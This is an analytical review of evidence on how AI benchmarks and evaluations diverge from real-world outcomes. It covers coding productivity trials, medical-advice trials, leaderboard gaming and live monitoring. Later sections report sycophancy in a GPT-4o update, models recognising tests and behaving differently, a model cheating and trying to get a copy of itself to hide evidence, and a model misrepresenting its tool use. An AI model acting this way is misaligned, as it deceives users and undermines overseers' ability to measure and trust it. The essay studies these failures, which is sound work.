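*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Leading models at the time solved 40 to 52 percent of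 the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

Developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. They misjudged this effect even though they predicted the length of individual tasks fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. A survey of these developers would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown, so self-reported time savings are a poor criterion for validating a benchmark.

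Developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so they could not make AI look better by splitting the AI tasks into smaller pieces. But they reported their own working times and knew when they were using AI. The raw averages differ by 34 percent. The 19 percent figure adjusts for the tasks with AI being slightly harder, according to the developers' forecasts.

A model can solve half of a benchmark's issues and still slow an expert down. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes without AI, and trying AI first costs 25 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. If AI succeeds 40 percent of the time and the developer otherwise starts again, the average is

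25 + 0.6 × 60 = 61 minutes

In that case, AI saves no time. A newcomer who would need two hours for the same task would average 97 minutes with AI, saving 23 minutes. An expert who would need half an hour would average 43 minutes with AI, losing 13 minutes. The benchmark score is the same in all three cases, but it doesn't include the time spent checking or the time the person would have needed alone.

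Becker and colleagues' observations fit this explanation. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. The developers also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. The researchers found evidence that five of 21 possible factors contributed to the slowdown, but they call this analysis speculative because the sample was too small to test so many explanations. They also warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

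Later evidence supports that warning. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so their age may not explain the difference.

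### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A patch that passes SWE-bench's tests may still not satisfy a project's maintainers, who also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review patches from five models and decide whether they would merge them (accept them into the project). The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

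In a METR study, project maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. On average, the share of issues with a patch the maintainers would merge was 35 percentage points lower than the share with a patch that passed the tests. Some of that gap reflects how strict or inconsistent maintainers are. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24 points. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

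The adjustment is uncertain because the human baseline comes from only 47 patches, which gives it a 95 percent interval of about 55 to 81 percent. Using the ends of that interval instead of 68 percent would put the gap at roughly 18 or 30 points. METR's intervals do not include this uncertainty. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, although OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that some tests reject correct code. METR checked this assumption on 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

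Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other parts of the program and sometimes for not fixing the problem. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse. The test scores therefore did not reflect a difference in quality that mattered to maintainers.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback. A human programmer would normally revise a patch after the first review. OpenAI notes in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that the original issues and fixes often came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors.

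When developers work with the models, the gap may close. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging) were about as likely to be merged with an "AI-created" label as without one. This does not show that the code was equally good, because the company chose which pull requests to label and its reviews became less thorough as the number of pull requests grew.

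Research is harder than software to score with tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

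This suggests that a good score for running experiments does not show that a model can produce research that specialists accept. Two cases are too few to show how often specialists reject such research, because even if they accepted half of it, they would reject both cases a quarter of the time. Researchers who have already worked on a question may also favour their own approach to it. Their judgement is still closer to the one that matters in science than a test of whether the code runs.

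### Good advice that does not reach the patient

The users in the programming trial were experts who could check the AI's work, but members of the public who ask for medical advice usually can't. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether models that do well on medical exams help such people. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home.

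Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had drawn up lists of relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% on average | below 34.5% | better than the model users |
| Chose the best course of action | 56.3% on average | below 44.2% | no significant difference |

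The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. For example, if a third of the model users named one, about 47 percent of the control group would have done so.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations. They often failed to do so because users had not described all the symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and users added symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants then left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them relevant, and users were hardly better than the models at identifying the relevant ones.

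The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Part of the difference in the first row may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to be correct, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But list length can't explain why participants chose the best course of action less often than GPT-4o and Command R+ did alone, since participants and models all had to choose exactly one.

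Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the problem. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they compared the participants' score with the model's score on medical exam questions about the same topic. The exam score was higher in 26 of them, and the two scores were largely uncorrelated. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients got better results than real people, with less realistic variation, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people. A developer who tests a medical chatbot on simulated users could therefore miss the main way it fails.

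Professional training does not necessarily enable people to use AI well. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which AI did not help radiologists read chest X-rays more accurately, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

Laboratory work is harder still to assess because a person has to carry out the model's advice by hand. Developers worry that models with high scores on biology tests could help untrained people do dangerous work. Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this in a randomised trial with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. Of the novices with access to models, 5.2 percent succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

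These percentages match four successes among 77 people and five among 76. With so few successes, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the model group. A very large benefit is unlikely, but models might still have doubled the success rate. Citing the trial as proof that models give novices no help would be a mistake, especially as the models tested are now more than a year old.

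### More code without as many finished products

A model can also do its task well but have little effect on the final result, because people still have to do the next task. A study by He and colleagues observed this at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The measure of productivity was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

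Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase also reflects other changes at the company, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among developers whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if adopters' output rose from 20 pull requests to 30 (a factor of 1.5) while the others' rose from 20 to 24 (a factor of 1.2), the estimated effect of AI would be a factor of 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25.

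The main estimate for April 2026 is 1.46. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use. The size of the gain is uncertain, partly because productive developers may use AI more. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14 to 42 percent, depending on the statistical method.

A company that sets a target for pull requests may get more of them without more work getting done, as Goodhart's law would predict. The researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, whereas splitting the same work into more pull requests would have made it smaller. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. However, bug fixes grew faster than new features, and the researchers could not tell how many of the bugs came from AI-written code.

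Human review did not keep up with the growth in code changes. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI review tools took over much of the work. The rates of reversed changes and follow-up fixes showed no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss many defects, including code that is hard to maintain.

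Review at other organisations has changed less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI repositories from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The review rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for most of it.

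Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the effect of AI through the later stages of software production. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. The table shows how much output rose at each stage after developers had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work independently.

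| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. To explain the difference, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

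[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ describes how much the stage depends on the previous one, and σ describes how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With an illustrative θ of 0.5, 2.8 times as much input raises the stage's output by 24 percent, and unlimited input would raise it by only 26 percent. If the model is right, even a perfect score on a coding benchmark would be weak evidence of how much more software a company will release, unless AI also takes over reviewing, planning and testing.

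A count of releases may understate the benefit, because a team that publishes once a month can put more into each release. But Demirer and colleagues also studied four app marketplaces and found that total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace, although most had more new apps after mid-2025. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for internal use.

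### Do the results still apply to newer models?

A trial takes months to run and more months to publish, so the models it tests are usually out of date by the time the results appear. This is a much stronger objection to some of these studies than to others.

| Study | Models or tools | Most likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | People and models exchange too little information |
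| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Experts work faster alone on complex, familiar code |
| Hong and colleagues | Models from mid-2025 | Unclear, and there may be no gap |
| METR, merge decisions | Five models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tests score only part of code quality |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Engineering is only part of research |
| He and colleagues | Tools in use up to April 2026 | Too few reviewers |
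| Demirer and colleagues | Tools from 2022 to 2026 | Later stages depend on human effort |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had high benchmark scores when they failed to help, so inferring benefit from a high score was unsound at the time. Their exact results are weak evidence about current models, but a newer model's higher score is not enough to show that the inference has become sound.

Whether a gap persists depends on its cause. A better model could ask patients about missing symptoms, make fewer mistakes that a programmer has to clean up, or learn to follow a project's conventions. METR reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. But if the cause is limited review capacity, a faster model gives reviewers more work. That gap would close only if people trusted the code enough to review less of it, or if AI could review it reliably.

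METR (2026) tried to update its trial but ran into a problem with the method. The second experiment began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. For the original developers, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so neither group's result rules out a slowdown.

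METR considers these estimates unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 15 percent of the total time. But if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will measure no saving.

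The true speedup was therefore probably larger than the estimates. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials that assign AI access by developer instead of by task. Assigning by developer would stop participants from choosing tasks to suit the trial, but those who rely on AI most might still refuse to join.

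Despite these problems, there is good evidence that some benchmark progress has carried over to real work. The original developers went from an estimated slowdown to an estimated speedup within about a year, and selection probably made the change look smaller than it was. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete raised commits by 40 percent. Adding the first kind of agent brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding the second brought it to 180 percent. Software releases also rose, though far less. The effects followed the dates of major model launches.

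He and colleagues could not confirm that the rise in output was linked to particular models. Output rose after the launches of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and many people regarded the last two as large advances. But they found an equally large effect when they tested a made-up launch date in August 2025. Developers were using AI more every month, and the effect of greater use looks the same in the data as the effect of a better model.

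Random assignment can separate the two, and the medical trial assigned people to different models at random. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the best course of action in 64.7 percent of cases, Command R+ in 55.5 percent and Llama 3 in 48.8 percent. But none of the three groups of users did significantly better than people without a model, so GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3 brought its users no clear benefit. A similar trial comparing an older and a newer model would show directly whether a gain in benchmark scores helps users.

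## Observations of deployed systems

A popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, so live use can expose faults that no one thought to test for. Live use also produces scores, such as users' ratings and votes, which can mislead a developer as easily as a benchmark can.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

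The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the balance between them affects how the models behave. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

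Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations (tests on fixed datasets) generally looked good. So did the A/B test, a live comparison in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. The company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

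The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. The results could therefore improve without the answers getting better. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who rates an answer seconds after reading it doesn't yet know whether the advice was good.

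OpenAI watched early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

After the April failure, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the A/B test looks good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try new versions early. In August, OpenAI (2025) reported in its account of a joint evaluation with Anthropic that GPT-5 had improved substantially on sycophancy. Outsiders can't compare that improvement with the April failure, because neither account of the failure gives a rate of sycophancy before or after the update.

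In this case the testers' unease was a better guide than the metrics, but one case doesn't show how often such unease is justified. A company that held back every update that felt slightly off to someone would also hold back good ones.

### What a vote on Chatbot Arena measures

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks language models using visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous models. The operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to estimate a strength for each language model, and report the strengths on the Elo scale used in chess. On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them, and one with a ten-point lead about 51 percent.

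Because visitors write their own prompts, a developer can't simply train a model on the answers to a fixed test. The votes are direct evidence of which answer the visitor preferred, but weaker evidence that the answer was correct. Visitors may not check it, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that even paid evaluators often approve persuasive wrong answers.

Votes also depend on presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, was a response to people who wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. When the group controlled for the length and formatting of answers, the ranking changed. Arena, the organisation that now runs the site, explains that the method adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

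log-odds that A beats B = strength(A) − strength(B) + style effect × (style of A − style of B)

The first version used four style features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. If model A wins 60 percent of its votes against model B, its log-odds of winning are 0.41. If the extra length of A's answers accounts for 0.30 of this, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to winning about 53 percent of votes.

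The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more valid, because longer answers sometimes contain more useful information, and the adjustment removes credit for that as well as for padding. The adjustment also covers only features the operators have thought of. *From Lists to Emojis* warns that models can exploit people's liking for lists, bold text and emojis to rank higher, and Arena later added emojis and emotional tone to its controls.

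### Private variants and selective reporting

A developer can also gain from how the leaderboard works. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million votes and 243 models, and found that some companies had tested several private versions of a model on the site and could publish the best one's score. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten.

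Choosing the highest of many scores overstates the winner's quality, just as best-of-n sampling selects for a reward model's errors. If 27 identical models are each scored with a standard error of ten points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

To test whether a company can gain by publishing only its highest Arena score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from that noise.

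The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and says the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. If the score gives every vote equal weight, another 3,000 votes would halve the gain.

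Variants can also differ in quality. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that did about equally well on internal tests scored 1,059 and 1,097 on Arena, with nine models between them. Arena approves of developers using its votes to find their best model. This helps the public only if people can use the winning version, and Singh and colleagues point out that Arena did not guarantee this.

The two sides also disagree about access to data, although their counts nearly agree when they cover the same models. Singh and colleagues estimate that proprietary models received 61.4 percent of the site's data, open-weight models 29.7 percent and fully open-source models 8.9 percent. Arena disputes the last figure and puts the share of open models at 40.9 percent. Arena's figure includes open-weight models, and the study's total for open-weight and fully open-source models is 38.6 percent.

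Singh and colleagues trained models on mixes containing different shares of Arena data. Increasing the share from zero to 70 percent raised the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena replies that this result is not evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model-based judge. The experiment does show that this kind of training can raise a score much more than it raises general ability. No one has tested whether human voters would favor the trained models as much as the judge did.

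Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. The two sides still disagree about whether private testing was a privilege for a few companies or, as Arena maintains, a published policy open to all. Arena did agree to one useful change for developers that test more than ten variants in parallel: the released model's score will be provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

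### When a model recognises the test

A safety test can predict a model's behaviour in deployment only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its behaviour differ. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of ordinary conversations but in only 0.2 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 percent of the test conversations, the measured rate will be 0.38 percent, less than a fifth of the rate in ordinary conversations.

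Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that current models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced their alignment test results to some extent.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used three measures to compare GPT-5.2's behaviour in real conversations and in tests.

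| Measure | Real conversations | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| A detector classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how someone will oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.8–76.0% |

The first row shows how recognisable the tests are, not how often the model recognised them. The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read each finished conversation and had to classify it. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The other two rows come from the model's own reasoning during the task, so they are better evidence that it recognised the tests.

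In 2025, Apollo Research reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that in 48 percent of samples GPT-5 reasoned about how the environment would be graded. In 2026, according to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol expressed awareness of an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The 2025 figure isn't directly comparable with the 2026 figures, because reasoning about grading is a broader category than stating that a test concerns alignment.

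The fall from 43 to 16 percent may not be an improvement either, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, in which case the measured rate falls while the problem remains. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI itself warns in the model's documentation against taking the fall as reassurance.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) similarly writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It considers this plausible partly because OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR does not think pre-release tests can settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

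### Replaying real conversations before release

Tests can be made less recognisable by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. A model-based judge, GPT-5 Thinking, labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with each label is the forecast for live use, which the researchers check after the release by applying the same judge to real traffic.

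OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before anyone looked at the live results, but these forecasts included an improvement to the method made after the release. Forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

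Among the types of disallowed content whose rate in deployment changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that caused problems in the past, were correct 54 percent of the time.

However, the replay did not beat a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues compared the two for GPT-5.4. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better on average. It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine whose rates changed less. The result for the 11 behaviours makes the replay look better than it is, because the researchers selected them for having changed, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them. A developer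 doesn't know before release which behaviours those will be.

Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this may show only that the method separates common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any difference from the live rate had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without the simulation errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

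The check after release can miss the judge's errors, because the same judge labels both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all cases in both, the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. The comparison tests whether the replayed conversations are representative, but checking the judge's accuracy requires human labels. OpenAI had validated the judges for earlier reports, though the researchers acknowledge that the judges may be imperfect.

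Sample size also limits which failures the method can detect. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers still need tests that deliberately provoke such failures.

The replayed conversations largely solved the problem of recognisable tests. The detector classified 5.1 percent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real traffic. Agents are harder to replay, because they change files and call outside services, and an unreleased model could do damage. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They then gave a discriminator model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. With the simplest form of imitation, it chose wrongly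 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses, the error rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A stronger discriminator might still tell the sessions apart.

Outside researchers don't have private conversations to replay, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were still informative, though in Williams and colleagues' comparison they were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They were much worse for agentic behaviours, such as misrepresenting completed work, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

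### Drift in live judges

A judge that checks answers in a live product can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. Suppose a judge passes 95 percent of good answers and wrongly passes 30 percent of bad ones. When 80 percent of a system's answers are good, about 7 percent of the answers that reach users are bad. If users start asking harder questions and only 60 percent of the system's answers are good, that figure rises to about 17 percent. Dussert makes the same point about regulation, arguing that a system that complied with the rules when auditors assessed it can stop complying once people use it differently.

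The judge itself can also change, for instance when the company that hosts it updates it. A developer can distinguish this from a change in the answers being judged by rescoring a fixed set of labelled answers every week. If those scores move, the judge has changed. If they stay the same but the judge disagrees more with people about new answers, the answers have changed.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that Netflix monitors in live use. Language models write short messages that tell viewers why they might like a title, for example because it resembles a film they have watched. The judge checks each message against three essential criteria. If the message fails, the judge's reason goes back to the writing model, which gets up to three more attempts before the system drops the message.

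Retries help a good writing model, but they also give the judge more chances to pass a bad message. Suppose every draft is bad and the judge has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly passing each one. Within four attempts, 59 percent of messages will pass. The pass rate after retries is therefore a weaker measure of quality than the pass rate of first drafts.

Netflix ran a five-week A/B test with tens of millions of members to see whether the explanatory messages were useful. Members who saw them watched 0.2 percent more titles that were new to them than members who did not, and had 0.3 percent more sessions in which they found something to play. Both differences were statistically significant but very small. A relative increase of 0.2 percent would, for example, raise new titles from 20 percent of viewing to 20.04 percent.

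The test shows that the whole feature had a small benefit, but not how much the judge contributed, because no group saw explanations that the judge had not checked. Creating such a group would have been risky, but without it the test can't rule out that a worse judge would have produced the same benefit.

During the test, at least three people labelled each of about 300 messages a week, with extra weight on newer titles. Kong and colleagues took the majority label as correct and scored the judge and each rater against it. An alert is triggered if

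judge's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

If three raters score 0.86, 0.90 and 0.94, the standard deviation is 0.04 and the judge must score at least 0.82. If the messages are harder and the raters score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the threshold falls to 0.60. The lower threshold avoids penalizing the judge for messages that people also find difficult, but it makes the check most lenient when the labels are least certain. The standard deviation is also a rough estimate with only three raters.

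When an alert occurs, the system automatically revises the judge's criteria, and a person has to approve the new version. No alert occurred in the five weeks of live use, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they have validated the automatic response only offline. They also acknowledge that experiments lasting months can't show how the system would cope with changes over years.

Human raters noticed problems with the messages that the agreement scores did not reflect. Some messages met every essential criterion but were still confusing. Others compared two stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix rewrites the guidelines for both the raters and the judge. Agreement between them may then stay high while the meaning of a pass changes, so pass rates from before and after a revision aren't directly comparable.

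### Uncertain causes and uncounted failures

OpenAI calls its explanation of the sycophantic update an early assessment. The update changed several things at once and the rollback reversed all of them, so the sequence of events can't show which change was responsible. A direct test would have been to retrain the model with everything except the thumbs-up signal and compare sycophancy in the two versions, but OpenAI doesn't mention such a test in either of its accounts.

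Comparing a model's record in deployment with its successor's is also unreliable. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. Some of that variation may come from new system prompts or from changes in what people ask. A developer might therefore blame a new model for a rise that would have happened anyway. Keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old model for a few weeks after a release would let the developer compare the two models over the same period.

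Failures that nobody reports are harder to deal with. Netflix received no complaints about the quality of its explanations, but a viewer who reads a misleading one will probably choose another film rather than complain. Sycophancy is harder still, because a user who enjoys the flattery has no reason to complain and may press thumbs-up. Changes in the number of complaints are also hard to interpret. If complaints double in a week, failures may have doubled, or news coverage may have made users twice as likely to report them.

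Checking a random sample of conversations can reveal failures that users don't report, but only if the sample includes the people affected. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT traffic excluded business customers, developers using its API, users who had not agreed to the use of their data, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A failure that occurred mainly when people uploaded documents would have been mostly missing from the study's rates, however many conversations it analysed.
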